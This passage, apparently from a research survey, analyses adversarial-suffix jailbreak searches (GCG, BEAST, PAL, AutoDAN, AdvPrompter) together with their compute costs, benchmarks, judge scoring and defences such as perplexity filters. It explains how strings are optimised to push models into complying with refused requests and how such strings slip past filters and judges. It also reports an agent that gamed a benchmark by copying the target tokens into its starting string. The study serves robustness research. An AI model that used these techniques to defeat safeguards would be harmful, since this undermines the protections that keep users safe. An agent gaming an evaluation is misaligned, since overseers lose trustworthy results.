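Other relaxations do use gradients. Wallace and colleagues tried taking a small gradient step and moving to the nearest token, but found this converged more slowly than their linear estimate. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, the relaxation methods PEZ and GBDA ended with losses of 2.3 and 2.9 on Vicuna-7B and never produced an exact target. However, the comparison favoured GCG because all methods ran for 500 steps, but GCG scored 512 candidates per step while PEZ and GBDA each updated 16 strings.

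### What appending and replacing each make difficult

A language model that reads from left to right computes a token's activations from that token and the ones before it. A search that appends tokens can therefore store the results for everything earlier and compute only the new token and those after it. Suppose there are 100 tokens of fixed text, a string of 20, and 10 more tokens for the closing markers and the target. Scoring a new last token in the string requires processing 11 tokens instead of 130. Replacing a token at a random position changes the activations from there on, so scoring a replacement requires processing 20.5 tokens on average. Both methods can store the results for the fixed text, but appending then needs about half as much computation per candidate.

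A substitution search compares complete strings, so it doesn't have to estimate how good a finished string will be from the loss of a prefix. Relying on that estimate is the main weakness of beam search with a target-forcing loss. However, a substitution search can get stuck at strings like `bc` that no single replacement improves.

Fixing the length also restricts the search. Thompson and Sklar ran searches from starting strings of different lengths, allowing each to grow or shrink by at most 10%. The loss levelled off at lower values for longer strings. But when the objective included fluency and the search started from a long string of random tokens, patches of English, French or Japanese appeared in different places and grew, so the text was fluent locally but made no sense as a whole. This is to be expected when a search changes one token at a time, because translating a French patch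 word by word would pass through less fluent strings. Starting from an empty or very short string, or from text written by a person, avoided the problem.

Insertions and deletions let a substitution search change the string's length, but the gradient estimate doesn't cover them directly. HotFlip treats an insertion as a chain of replacements. To turn `lake` into `flake`, it replaces `l` with `f`, `a` with `l`, `k` with `a`, `e` with `k`, and the empty slot after the word with `e`. It adds the five estimates and divides by √10, because longer chains would otherwise tend to have larger totals. In a long string of tokens, an insertion near the beginning would need a chain almost as long as the string, and the estimate for each replacement would add its own error.

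For each candidate, FLRT chooses at random whether to delete, insert, replace or append a token, instead of estimating these effects first. It then computes the edited candidate's true loss. New tokens come from a language model, as in BEAST. FLRT draws several different tokens from the model's predictions and picks one of them with equal probability. In the earlier example, `York` had a probability of 0.9 after `New`, but if it is one of 15 tokens drawn, FLRT picks it only one time in 15. FLRT therefore tries improbable tokens much more often than plain sampling would.

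The first version of EPO replaced tokens, and a later version added insertions, deletions and replacements sampled from the model. ADAPT builds its first strings with a beam search, then refines them by replacing tokens.

| Method | Strings retained | Mutation | Source of the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | A beam of 10 | Replace, insert or delete a character | Gradient estimates, with no exact scoring of the shortlist |
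| Universal triggers | A beam of 1 to 5 | Replace, going from left to right | Gradient shortlist |
| AutoPrompt | One | Replace at one chosen position | Gradient shortlist |
| GCG | One | Replace at random positions | Random draws from gradient shortlists |
| BEAST | A beam | Append | Samples from the model |
| Query-based search | A buffer of 128 | Replace at random positions | Random tokens, filtered by a second model |
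| EPO, later version | One for each fluency weight | Replace, insert or delete | Gradient shortlist or samples from the model |
| FLRT | A buffer | Replace, insert, delete or append | Samples from the model |

### How much the gradient helps

*Functional Homotopy* (Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the token GCG ranks first would be the best replacement if the loss were linear. In practice, two tokens' embeddings are often too far apart for that assumption to hold. *GlitchMiner* (2024), which looks for tokens that a model handles abnormally, considers only tokens close to the current one to keep its estimates accurate. As a result, it can't jump straight to a distant token, even a much better one.

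Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimates on 50 features of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they took the strings that GCG had passed through on its best and worst attempts and generated new one-token replacements within them. Half came from a gradient shortlist of 1,024 tokens and half from the model's own next-token predictions. They then recorded the gradient rank of every replacement that raised the feature's value.

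The improvements from the shortlist were spread almost evenly over all 1,024 ranks, whereas accurate estimates would have put most of them near the top. But the improvements near the top were larger and accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. GCG draws from its shortlist with equal probability, so it makes no use of this difference in size.

Despite the even spread, the gradient seems useful for narrowing the vocabulary to a promising part, but of little use for ranking the tokens within it. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the whole shortlist lies within the top 0.4%. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from the entire vocabulary, improvements were more common among those with favourable gradients.

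Among the replacements sampled from the model, the successful ones were concentrated at both ends of the gradient's ranking. Those at the bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, and Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the gradient systematically undervalues such tokens. They may be right, but they show ranks only for the replacements that succeeded. If the model proposes punctuation very often, many successes would appear at those ranks even if most such proposals failed.

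Wang and colleagues conclude from their own experiments that token gradients are only marginally better than choosing tokens at random. They instead use gradients to adjust the model's weights, which, unlike tokens, can change by small amounts. They first train the model until a fixed starting string has a low loss, saving versions along the way. They then go back through the saved versions towards the original model, using random search at each one to bring the string's loss back down. On Llama-2 and Llama-3 they report success rates 20% to 30% higher than those of existing methods.

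Hayase and colleagues also call the gradient a "rather weak signal", and one version of their search doesn't use it. But one of their results shows that the choice of filter can matter a great deal. The search produced the exact target string in 79% of cases when the target model, Vicuna-7B, was also the filter, but in 39% when the filter was the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, even though the search still used the target model's true losses to choose which strings to keep.

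Even a gradient that improves the candidates only slightly may be worth computing, because it adds little computation. As Zhao and colleagues point out, GCG needs one forward and one backward pass to build its shortlists, and then a forward pass for every candidate. A backward pass usually takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the gradient accounts for about 0.6% of the total with 512 candidates and about 9% with 32. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the backward pass in GCG with a predicted gradient, but at 512 candidates per step, removing that pass would save less than half a percent of the computation.

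The case for gradients is weakest when the string has to be readable, because most of the tokens on a gradient shortlist would make the text implausible, while a language model proposes plausible ones directly. Paulus and colleagues made AutoDAN much faster by giving it samples from their trained proposer, which supports this. But that proposer had already learned from many successful strings, so the experiment doesn't show that an untrained model could replace the gradient.

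## What a fixed amount of computation buys

A beam search stops when its string has n tokens, but a substitution search can continue indefinitely. To compare them fairly, researchers usually give every method the same amount of compute, measured in FLOPs.

When a model processes a token, it uses almost every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. A forward pass therefore takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about 4. *Claudini* uses these figures, counting all input and output tokens but excluding embedding parameters.

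### The cost of one search

Each round of a beam search scores k continuations of b strings, so adding one token takes b × k evaluations. AdvPrompterOpt, the search that draws its survivors at random, uses b = 4, k = 48 and n = 30. Its first round scores only 48 candidates because it has no strings to extend yet. The total is

48 + 29 × 4 × 48 = 5,616 evaluations

Suppose the target model has 7 billion parameters and an average input has 60 tokens, including the fixed text and the target. The search then takes

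5,616 × 60 × 2 × 7 × 10⁹ ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs

The proposer and the base model add at most about 4% to the computation. Each needs only 117 passes, because one pass on a parent gives the probabilities of all 48 continuations.

The setting k = 48 counts the candidates for one string, so with four strings in the beam, each added token takes 192 evaluations. One iteration of GCG takes 512, and the whole search takes about as much computation as 11 such iterations. A full GCG run of 500 iterations scores 256,000 candidates, which takes about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs under the same assumptions. Ben-Tov and Sharif allow each search 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and AdvPrompterOpt would use less than 2% of that.

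Paulus and colleagues also say that AdvPrompter is about 800 times as fast as earlier methods. This figure compares the trained proposer, which writes a string in one or two seconds without searching, with earlier methods that take at least 20 minutes. It excludes training, which takes 16 hours on two GPUs, or 1,920 GPU-minutes. If an earlier method needs 20 minutes on one GPU for each string, training the proposer saves computation only beyond about 96 strings.

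### What caching saves

The estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs assumes that the program processes all 60 tokens for every candidate, but a search that only appends tokens can store and reuse the results for the earlier ones. If the 60 tokens include 30 of fixed text, an average of 15 in the string, and 15 for the closing markers and the target, each evaluation processes only the new token and the 15 after the string. The search then takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs.

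For LLaMA-2-7B, the stored results take about half a megabyte of memory per token at 16-bit precision, or 24 megabytes for the 45 tokens of fixed text and string. A program that makes a separate copy for each of the 192 candidates needs about 4.5 gigabytes, while one that shares a single copy among the continuations of each parent needs less than 100 megabytes.

The formula in *Claudini* counts every token of every evaluation, so it ignores the computation that caching saves. Ben-Tov and Sharif take their counting method from the same earlier study. Such benchmarks can therefore overstate how much computation a well-written beam search uses, though this matters little if the search stops long before the limit.

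A FLOP count doesn't determine the running time either. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their version of GCG with nanoGCG, a popular implementation, using the same settings on Gemma-3-12B. After 500 iterations the average losses were similar, at 0.60 and 0.63, but their version took about 60 minutes and nanoGCG took about 149. They attribute the difference to software engineering. For example, nanoGCG repeatedly clears the GPU's memory cache.

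### Ways to spend a larger budget

For a model with 7 billion parameters and inputs of 60 tokens, 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs are enough for about 357,000 evaluations, or 63 AdvPrompterOpt searches. The table shows what this budget would allow if all of it went to a single change.

| Change | What the budget covers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Wider beam | b = 256 instead of 4 | Near-copies of one string can still fill the beam |
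| More continuations | k = 3,050 instead of 48 | Most of the extra tokens fit the text badly |
| Longer string | n = 430 instead of 30 | Each candidate costs more to score |
| Restarts | 63 separate searches | No search learns from the others |
| Refinement | One search, then about 680 iterations of GCG | The iterations have to run one after another |

Without caching, 63 times the computation allows a string only about 14 times as long, because a longer string needs more evaluations and each evaluation processes more tokens. A wider beam or a larger k leaves the number of rounds at 30, so with enough GPUs the bigger search could run in about the same time as the original.

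Restarts help only if the runs differ, so the search needs some randomness. In the three-token tree, random selection with a beam of two and a record of the best string found `ca` in 41% of runs. Three runs would find it about 79% of the time (1 − 0.59³) and take 27 evaluations in total. A single search with a beam of three always finds `ca` in 12 evaluations, so the wider beam is a better use of computation on this tree.

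A substitution search often involves a choice between one long run and several short ones. Suppose the average loss is 0.60 after 80 iterations and 0.50 after 500, and the losses of the short runs have a standard deviation of 0.15. The best of six short runs would have a loss of about 0.41, which is lower than the long run's average and takes 20 fewer iterations in total. If the standard deviation were 0.05, the best of six would only reach about 0.54, so the long run would be better. Short runs are worthwhile when results vary a lot between runs and further iterations reduce the loss only slightly.

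### Ten short runs or one long run

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Breadth Beats Depth*, tested this choice with GCG and two of its variants, I-GCG and GJO. They searched for one string that would make LLaMA-2-7B-Chat comply with many requests that it should refuse. They built the string on 20 requests and tested it on a standard set of 200. Their procedure, BOSS, divides 500 iterations as follows:

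1. Run the base method ten times for 30 iterations each, from the same starting string but with different random draws.
2. Select four of the ten resulting strings.
3. Continue each of these for 50 iterations.
4. Select one string from the ten short runs and the four continuations.

The baseline is a single run of 500 iterations. BOSS and the baseline each use 1.28 million evaluations, scoring 128 candidates per iteration on all 20 requests, not counting the small amount of computation in the two selection steps. The string that BOSS returns has gone through at most 80 iterations. Like successive halving, BOSS gives more computation to the candidates that look best after a short trial.

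BOSS also changes how the search chooses between strings. A string can have a low average loss because it does very well on easy requests, even if it does badly on hard ones. Suppose one string has losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 3.0 on four requests, and another has 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The first has the lower average, 0.90 compared with 0.95, but over the half of the requests with the highest losses, it averages 1.60 and the second averages 1.05. BOSS first sets aside strings that reach an acceptable loss on too few requests. It then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of the average loss over all requests and the average over the half with the highest losses.

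The table shows the percentage of requests the models complied with, averaged over three random seeds. The two middle columns each use the new ranking for one of the selections and the average loss for the other.

| Base method and model tested | One long run | New ranking in step 2 only | New ranking in step 4 only | BOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 43.7 | 55.0 | 65.2 | 78.7 |
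| I-GCG, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 29.8 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 66.8 |
| GJO, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 64.3 | 76.8 | 62.8 | 82.7 |
| GCG, average of seven other models | 52.5 | 57.0 | 66.6 | 69.7 |
| I-GCG, average of seven other models | 52.7 | 57.9 | 65.2 | 69.3 |
| GJO, average of seven other models | 59.1 | 64.1 | 68.7 | 71.6 |

The gains are large, but much of the improvement seems to come from the new ranking. With GCG on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the success rate is 55.0% when the new ranking is used only in step 2, and 78.7% with BOSS, which also uses it to pick the final string. The comparison doesn't include a single long run that saves strings along the way and chooses among them with the new ranking. It also lacks a version with ten short runs that uses the average loss for both selections, which would show the effect of breadth alone.

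Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of initial runs while keeping the total at 500 iterations. Several runs generally gave a higher average success rate on the other models than one run, and around ten runs often worked best. Beyond that, more runs did not reliably help, presumably because each continuation gets fewer iterations. This is better evidence for breadth, although the new ranking has almost nothing to choose from when there is only one initial run.

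The reported reduction in time is harder to explain. BOSS cut the search time from 471 to 195 minutes for GCG, from 410 to 172 for I-GCG and from 340 to 166 for GJO. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the staged search, but each method runs 500 iterations with or without BOSS, and BOSS also has to make the selections. It should therefore take slightly longer, unless it runs several searches in parallel or the implementations differ.

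In a repeat of the main comparison with strings built on Yi-1.5-9B-Chat, the average success rate on other models rose from 43.1% to 63.4% for GCG, from 28.1% to 59.8% for I-GCG and from 46.2% to 60.0% for GJO. The table's caption describes its standard deviations as placeholders, so the table gives no usable measure of how much the results varied. All these figures are success rates, so they don't establish that ten short runs reach a lower loss than one long run.

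### Fourteen methods under one limit

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the losses reached by 14 search methods on four open models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. They used 15 requests that the models should refuse, with three random seeds for each. Every method searched for a 20-token string that minimised the target-forcing loss, with a limit of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per search.

This gives 4 × 15 × 3 = 180 cases. In each case they ranked the methods by the lowest loss reached, then averaged each method's ranks across the cases. If all 14 methods were equally good, each would have a mean rank of about 7.5. With 180 cases, the mean ranks of two methods must differ by more than 1.48 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

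The leading methods are variants of GCG. PAL slightly changes how GCG samples candidates. MAC adds momentum, so each shortlist also depends on the gradients of earlier iterations. RAL is a version of PAL that uses random numbers instead of the gradient. The table gives their approximate mean ranks and roughly how many iterations the budget covers for 60-token inputs on a model with 8 billion parameters.

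| Method | Candidates per iteration | Iterations with 10¹⁶ FLOPs | Iterations with 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs | Mean rank at the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | 128 | 80 | 2,400 | 3 |
| MAC | 256 | 40 | 1,200 | 3.5 |
| GCG | 512 | 20 | 600 | 4.5 |
| RAL | 32 | 330 | 9,800 | 5 |

The two beam searches, BEAST and AdvDecoding, do worse than most of the other methods, and so do the relaxation methods PEZ and GBDA. HotFlip, which never computes the true losses of its candidates, is significantly worse than every other method.

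PAL and MAC score fewer candidates per iteration than GCG, so they can make more changes to the string. That may explain part of their lead, but both differ from GCG in other ways. Ben-Tov and Sharif added MAC's momentum to PAL to create McPAL. It had the best mean rank, but its lead over PAL and MAC was too small to be significant.

PAL's advantage over GCG is only just significant by their test. The test treats the 180 cases as independent, but three searches for the same request on the same model are likely to have similar results. If only 60 cases were independent, the difference needed for significance would be about 2.6, which is more than PAL's lead of about 1.5.

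RAL uses no gradients, and the difference between it and GCG is too small to be significant, so a search can match GCG without gradients. This supports the doubts about gradients in the previous section. However, PAL ranks about two places above RAL, and the main difference between them is that PAL uses a gradient. PAL and RAL also use different numbers of candidates per iteration, so comparing them doesn't isolate the gradient's effect. The gradient probably helps, but other changes to GCG can help more.

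### Testing beam search at smaller budgets

The beam searches could rank low because they use little computation. BEAST, with b = k = 15, makes 4,275 evaluations, about 1.4% of the number the budget allows on a model with 8 billion parameters. AdvDecoding, with b = 96 and k = 10, makes at most 19,200, or about 6%. Both then stop, while most of the other methods continue to improve their strings.

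To check how much the budget matters, Ben-Tov and Sharif recalculated the ranks using the best string each search had found after 10¹⁶, 3 × 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The rankings at the two larger budgets were very similar to the original ranking, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the correlation was only 0.58.

The beam searches ranked higher at small budgets than at large ones. They reached a low loss quickly and then levelled off. This makes sense because with 10¹⁶ FLOPs on an 8-billion-parameter model, BEAST can build its whole string, while GCG completes only about 20 iterations. GCG replaces one token per iteration, so it could replace all 20 of its random starting tokens only if it picked a different position every time.

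Even so, the beam searches did worse than PAL, RAL and MAC at the smaller budgets, so early stopping explains only part of their poor results. Ben-Tov and Sharif do not list GCG among the methods that did better, so a beam search may well compete with plain GCG at those budgets.

The benchmark doesn't show what a beam search could achieve with the full budget. That budget would allow about 73 independent runs of BEAST, and if their losses were roughly normally distributed, the lowest would be about 2.4 standard deviations below the average. A larger beam or a later round of replacements might help more. The low ranks therefore apply to BEAST and AdvDecoding with their standard settings, and other beam searches could do better.

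Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the comparison on four embedding models, with the aim of making a passage's embedding similar to those of a set of search queries. They used eight topics, three seeds and strings of 30 tokens. PAL, MAC and GCG again ranked highest, with mean ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14. The rank correlation with the first benchmark was 0.94, so the order of the methods is not specific to the target-forcing loss.

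### Starting from a string that already works

None of the 14 methods runs a beam search and then improves the result by replacing tokens, as ADAPT does for internal features. In a separate experiment, Ben-Tov and Sharif started MAC on Gemma-3-12B from a hand-written text designed to elicit compliance instead of from random tokens. They tested each final string on 100 new requests. The median success rate was more than double that with a random start, but results varied more between runs.

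They measured success rather than loss, and they didn't test the hand-written text without optimisation, so the text alone may account for much of the improvement. In the same study, a hand-written template with a row of exclamation marks where the optimised string would go succeeded 72% of the time. Replacing the exclamation marks with a string optimised for a single request added at most about six percentage points.

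### Random targets and restarted beam searches

*Claudini* restarts BEAST until the compute budget is used up and counts the best result. In its random-target test, which uses 15-token strings and ten-token targets, the budget is 10¹⁷ FLOPs. One search with b = k = 15 takes 3,150 evaluations, so the budget covers on the order of 100 searches on a 7-billion-parameter model.

The table shows average losses on targets that nobody used to develop or tune the methods. I-GCG-LSGM, the best of the older methods at its original settings, is a GCG variant that gives more weight to the part of the gradient that bypasses the model's layers. ADC is a relaxation method. It starts with a probability distribution over the vocabulary at each position and gradually concentrates it on a single token. "Tuned" means that a standard program searched for better settings.

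| Method | Average | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST, restarted | 13.58 | 12.74 | 11.34 | 17.98 | 14.91 | 10.94 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 |
| GCG | 4.43 | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 |
| I-GCG-LSGM | 3.23 | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| GCG, tuned | 3.26 | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.51 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 |
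| Agent-designed, version 53 | 1.85 | 0.72 | 4.17 | 3.30 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Agent-designed, version 82 | 1.85 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 |

The paper defines the loss as a sum over the ten target tokens, but these values make sense only as averages per token. If every token were equally probable, the average loss would be 10.4 for Llama-2 and about 12.5 for the Gemma models, which have larger vocabularies. BEAST's losses are higher than these baselines, at 11.34 on Llama-2-7B and 17.98 on Gemma-7B, despite the many restarts.

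Random targets are especially hard for BEAST, because a good string may have to contain the target's own tokens and BEAST rarely proposes improbable ones. GCG can find such tokens through the gradient, which covers the whole vocabulary. A target such as "The lake is calm" is easier for BEAST, because its words can appear in ordinary text. The benchmark shows that restarts can't make up for proposals that almost never include the necessary tokens, but BEAST's disadvantage is probably smaller on ordinary sentences.

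The agent-designed methods come from Claude Opus 4.6, running as a coding agent. In each of 100 experiments it read the earlier results, wrote a new search method and tested it on five random targets. It worked first on Qwen-2.5-7B, then Llama-2-7B, then Gemma-7B. Version 82 mainly combines ADC with the gradient scaling of I-GCG-LSGM. Much of the agent's work was adjusting settings, and the researchers found no fundamentally new algorithm among the results.

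The two agent-designed versions have an average loss of 1.85, about a quarter lower than the best tuned method, but the gain is uneven. On Llama-2-7B, both do worse than GCG with its original settings. On Gemma-2-2B, the original ADC reached a loss of 0.27, well below either version. The largest gains are on Qwen-2.5-7B and on Llama-3-8B, which the agent never used during development. The comparison also favours the agent somewhat, because it worked with three models while the tuning program used only Qwen-2.5-7B. Tuning alone lowered GCG's average loss from 4.43 to 3.26, so a new method that beats GCG at its original settings may not beat tuned GCG.

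Another agent, GPT-5.5, found a shortcut within eight attempts. The string is longer than the target, so its method put the target's own tokens into the starting string. On new targets for Qwen-2.5-7B, this method reached a loss of 0.04, compared with 0.26 for version 82. The researchers excluded it because they wanted to study search algorithms, not starting points.

The agents also depended on earlier work. With access to 33 existing methods and their results, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 on its development targets for Qwen-2.5-7B. When it started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss was 2.12. GPT-5.5's best losses under the same two conditions, without the shortcut, were 1.06 and 6.03.

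## What a low loss shows about the model

Researchers often run these searches to find out whether some input can push a model into behaviour that its developers tried to train away. If the search fails, they may conclude that the model is robust. If it reaches a low loss, they may conclude that the model behaves badly. Neither conclusion follows from the search result alone. To get from a failed search to a robust model, three further premises have to be true:

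1. If a suitable string existed, the search would have found it.
2. A string that produced the behaviour would have a low loss.
3. The inputs in the test represent the ones that matter.

### Would the search have found a suitable string?

Searches can miss strings with a much lower loss than the ones they find. In *Claudini*'s test with random targets on Qwen-2.5-7B, copying the target's tokens into the starting string brought the loss close to zero, while GCG and restarted BEAST stayed far above that.

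The choice of method matters just as much for requests that a model should refuse. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran four attacks on Gemma 3 1B, taking one response per request, in *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of their study of sampling. BEAST succeeded on 9% of requests, PAIR (in which one language model rewrites the request for another) on 18%, GCG on 25% and AutoDAN on 61%. This AutoDAN is a genetic algorithm, unrelated to the left-to-right method of the same name. Testing with BEAST alone would have made the model look fairly robust. AutoDAN's lead probably comes more from its starting point than from its search, because its handwritten templates already work well on this model before any optimisation.

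Ben-Tov and Sharif point out that common benchmarks for defences do not use the newer, stronger search methods, which can make a defence look better than it is.

No search can prove that a string doesn't exist. A developer can make the more modest claim that attacks rarely succeed below a certain amount of compute, which is still useful because attackers also have limited compute. Supporting that claim requires testing several strong attack methods and plotting their success rate against compute.

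*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) contains such curves for versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The largest model was much better protected against GCG than the smallest, but nearly as vulnerable to JailBroken, an attack that takes little computation. Some of the protection against GCG may be due to each evaluation taking about 14 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. The results agree with earlier findings that larger models are not consistently more robust and that more attack compute makes attacks predictably more successful.

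The defender can also use more computation on each answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that this made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models, more robust against many attacks, without any training on those attacks. Larger pre-training runs alone had brought little or no improvement. An attack's success rate against such a model therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of computation that the attacker and the defender each used.

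### Does the loss track the behaviour?

The target-forcing loss covers only the chosen words, usually the first few of an answer, so it doesn't reliably show whether the model will produce the intended behaviour. For example, someone testing whether a model will describe a lake might use the target "The lake is calm". A loss of 0.1 means that the model gives this sentence a probability of 0.90, but it might then add "is a sentence of four words" and stop without describing a lake. Another string might lead the model to write a long description that begins "Picture a sheet of grey water", even though the loss for the target is still 9.

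Some developers widen this gap on purpose. One of the four models that Beyer and colleagues tested, a Llama 2 model with deeper refusal training, has learned to return to a refusal even after a partly compliant opening.

Beyer and colleagues also scored the responses at each stage of GCG runs. The scores fell roughly into three groups: refusals, compliant answers that were incomplete or irrelevant, and harmful answers. As the search went on, refusals became rarer, but the remaining answers did not become much more harmful. One would expect this from a loss that rewards only the opening of a response. However, REINFORCE-GCG, whose loss uses a judge's scores, showed a very similar pattern, and the researchers could not explain why.

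In another experiment they gave GCG a loss with no target at all:

L(x) = −H, where H = −Σ p(v | x) log p(v | x)

The sum runs over all permitted first tokens v of the answer. H is the entropy of the model's prediction, and it is high when many first tokens are about equally probable. With four possible tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17, while four equal probabilities give 1.39. Minimising this loss makes the opening unpredictable, so a model that would almost always begin with a refusal sometimes begins differently.

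After five GCG iterations on Llama 3.1 8B, at least one of 50 responses succeeded for 64% of requests with the entropy loss and 46% with the target-forcing loss. On the Llama 2 model with deeper refusal training, the figures after 250 iterations were 55% and 52%. Beyer and colleagues suspect that this model's training covered only one kind of compliant opening. The entropy search can succeed without trying to make a particular answer probable, so failing to force one chosen sentence is poor evidence that the model will refuse.

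The best argument for the target-forcing loss is that it ranks search methods well. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark, the ranking by loss correlated at 0.90 with the ranking by success rate. That justifies using the loss to compare methods, but a developer can't infer from it how high the loss must be before a model is safe. A defence can also break the relationship between loss and success rate.

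### Do the tested inputs represent those that matter?

A typical test uses about 100 requests and adds a string at the end of each. If all 100 searches fail, the true success rate on similar requests could still be 3%, because at that rate all 100 would fail about 5% of the time. Requests that differ from those tested could have a much higher rate.

The test also fixes things that an attacker can change, such as the wording of the request, the number of turns in the conversation and the number of attempts. The JailBroken results show how much this can matter, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would look robust in a test that used only GCG. Taking 50 responses instead of the usual one has a similar effect.

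A fixed set of inputs is easier to justify for comparing two versions of the same model, because both are tested on the same inputs. Even then, if the developer has trained the model on similar inputs, an improvement may not carry over to different ones.

### From a low loss to bad behaviour

The opposite inference, from a low loss to a model that behaves badly, rests on three assumptions. The token string has to stay the same when it is converted to text and back, or nobody can send it to a hosted model. The forced opening has to lead to the bad behaviour. The string also has to change how the model behaves. Even without an added string, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one successful response to 65% of requests when Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses to each.

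Whether the input needs to be realistic depends on the concern. An attacker needs only one working string, however strange, and can read the answer to check that it worked. A low loss followed by a verified answer therefore shows that an attack is possible, but no number of failed searches can rule one out. If the concern is ordinary use, a gibberish string is weak evidence of what most people will encounter. The same caution applies to strings that strongly activate an internal feature but would never occur in normal text.

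### How scoring changes the success rate

Paulus and colleagues compared two ways of deciding whether an answer counts as a success. The simpler one searches the answer for typical refusal phrases and counts a success if it finds none. The stricter one, StrongREJECT, has GPT-4 read the request and the answer and give a score between 0 and 1. The table shows the results on new requests, in per cent. AutoDAN here is the left-to-right method.

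| Model attacked | Method | Ten attempts: phrases | Ten attempts: judge | One attempt: phrases | One attempt: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | AdvPrompter | 87.5 | 72.8 | 33.4 | 22.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN | 84.9 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 51.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 82.7 | 69.0 | 36.7 | 46.0 |
| Mistral-7B | AdvPrompter | 96.1 | 85.5 | 54.3 | 35.1 |
| Mistral-7B | AutoDAN | 86.5 | 71.3 | 51.9 | 23.4 |
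| Mistral-7B | GCG | 99.0 | 89.3 | 46.2 | 41.4 |

With ten attempts, scoring by the judge instead of by refusal phrases lowered every figure by about 10 to 15 percentage points and left the order of the methods unchanged. Paulus and colleagues say that the order stays the same in general, but with one attempt on Mistral-7B, AdvPrompter comes first by refusal phrases and GCG by the judge.

GCG's one-attempt figure on Vicuna-7B even rises, from 36.7 to 46.0. This is possible because the phrase test can miss successes as well as overcount them. It counts an apology followed by a full answer as a refusal, and an answer to a different, harmless question as a success. The judge's figures are also average scores, so two answers rated 0.5 count as much as one complete success and one refusal.

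Judges also make mistakes, so *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) multiplies each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that really are harmful. Suppose attack A has a measured success rate of 60% and a precision of 0.5, while attack B has 45% and 0.8. The corrected rates are 30% and 36%, which puts B ahead. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request, had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. An attack that makes many attempts gives the judge more chances to accept a harmless answer. The paper recommends collecting several accepted answers for each request before counting it as a success.

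*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that a judge's resistance to manipulation depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. Long optimised strings could substantially inflate the scores from one system, PAI-Judge. A search that includes a judge's score in its loss may therefore find strings that lead to answers the judge scores wrongly. A different judge, or a person, should score the final answers.

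### Perplexity filters and readable strings

A perplexity filter rejects any input whose perplexity under a language model is above a threshold, which the developer sets high enough to let ordinary text through. The filter works well against gibberish. In Paulus and colleagues' experiments on Vicuna-7B, the strings from GCG had an average perplexity of about 91,000, compared with 76 for AutoDAN and 12 for AdvPrompter.

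A perplexity of 91,000 corresponds to an average negative log-probability of 11.4 per token. Equal probabilities for all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give 10.4, so GCG's tokens were, on average, less probable than under a uniform distribution. A perplexity threshold of 1,000 would block these strings and admit almost any normal sentence.

No useful perplexity threshold would block AdvPrompter's strings, which have a perplexity of 12. Thompson and colleagues measured a loss of 3.7 per token on short excerpts of ordinary text, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 40. They used a different model, so the comparison is rough, but a filter strict enough to block AdvPrompter's strings would probably block most of what people write.

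*TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter of this kind on several attacks. The filter cut GCG's success rate from 71% to 9% on Vicuna-13B and from 28% to 4% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The genetic version of AutoDAN, which produces text that resembles natural language, kept its success rates of 49% and 61% on the same two models.

An attacker who knows about the perplexity filter can add a fluency penalty to the loss or draw candidate tokens from a language model, as BEAST does. The filter can still make the search harder, because it rules out many of the strings with the lowest target-forcing loss. On LLaMA-2-7B, the hardest model in Paulus and colleagues' comparison, strings from the more successful version of AdvPrompter had an average perplexity of 159, compared with 87 for the less successful version.

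### Training on the strings that a search finds

Developers can also use the strings to train the model. Paulus and colleagues had AdvPrompter write 2,000 inputs for each of two models, paired every input with a refusal, and fine-tuned the models on these pairs for one pass. They then measured how often at least one of six strings from the same AdvPrompter succeeded on validation requests.

| | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B |
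|---|---|---|
| Success before fine-tuning, six attempts | 81.8% | 93.3% |
| Success after fine-tuning, six attempts | 3.8% | 1.9% |
| General knowledge score before | 47.1 | 59.4 |
| General knowledge score after | 46.9 | 59.1 |

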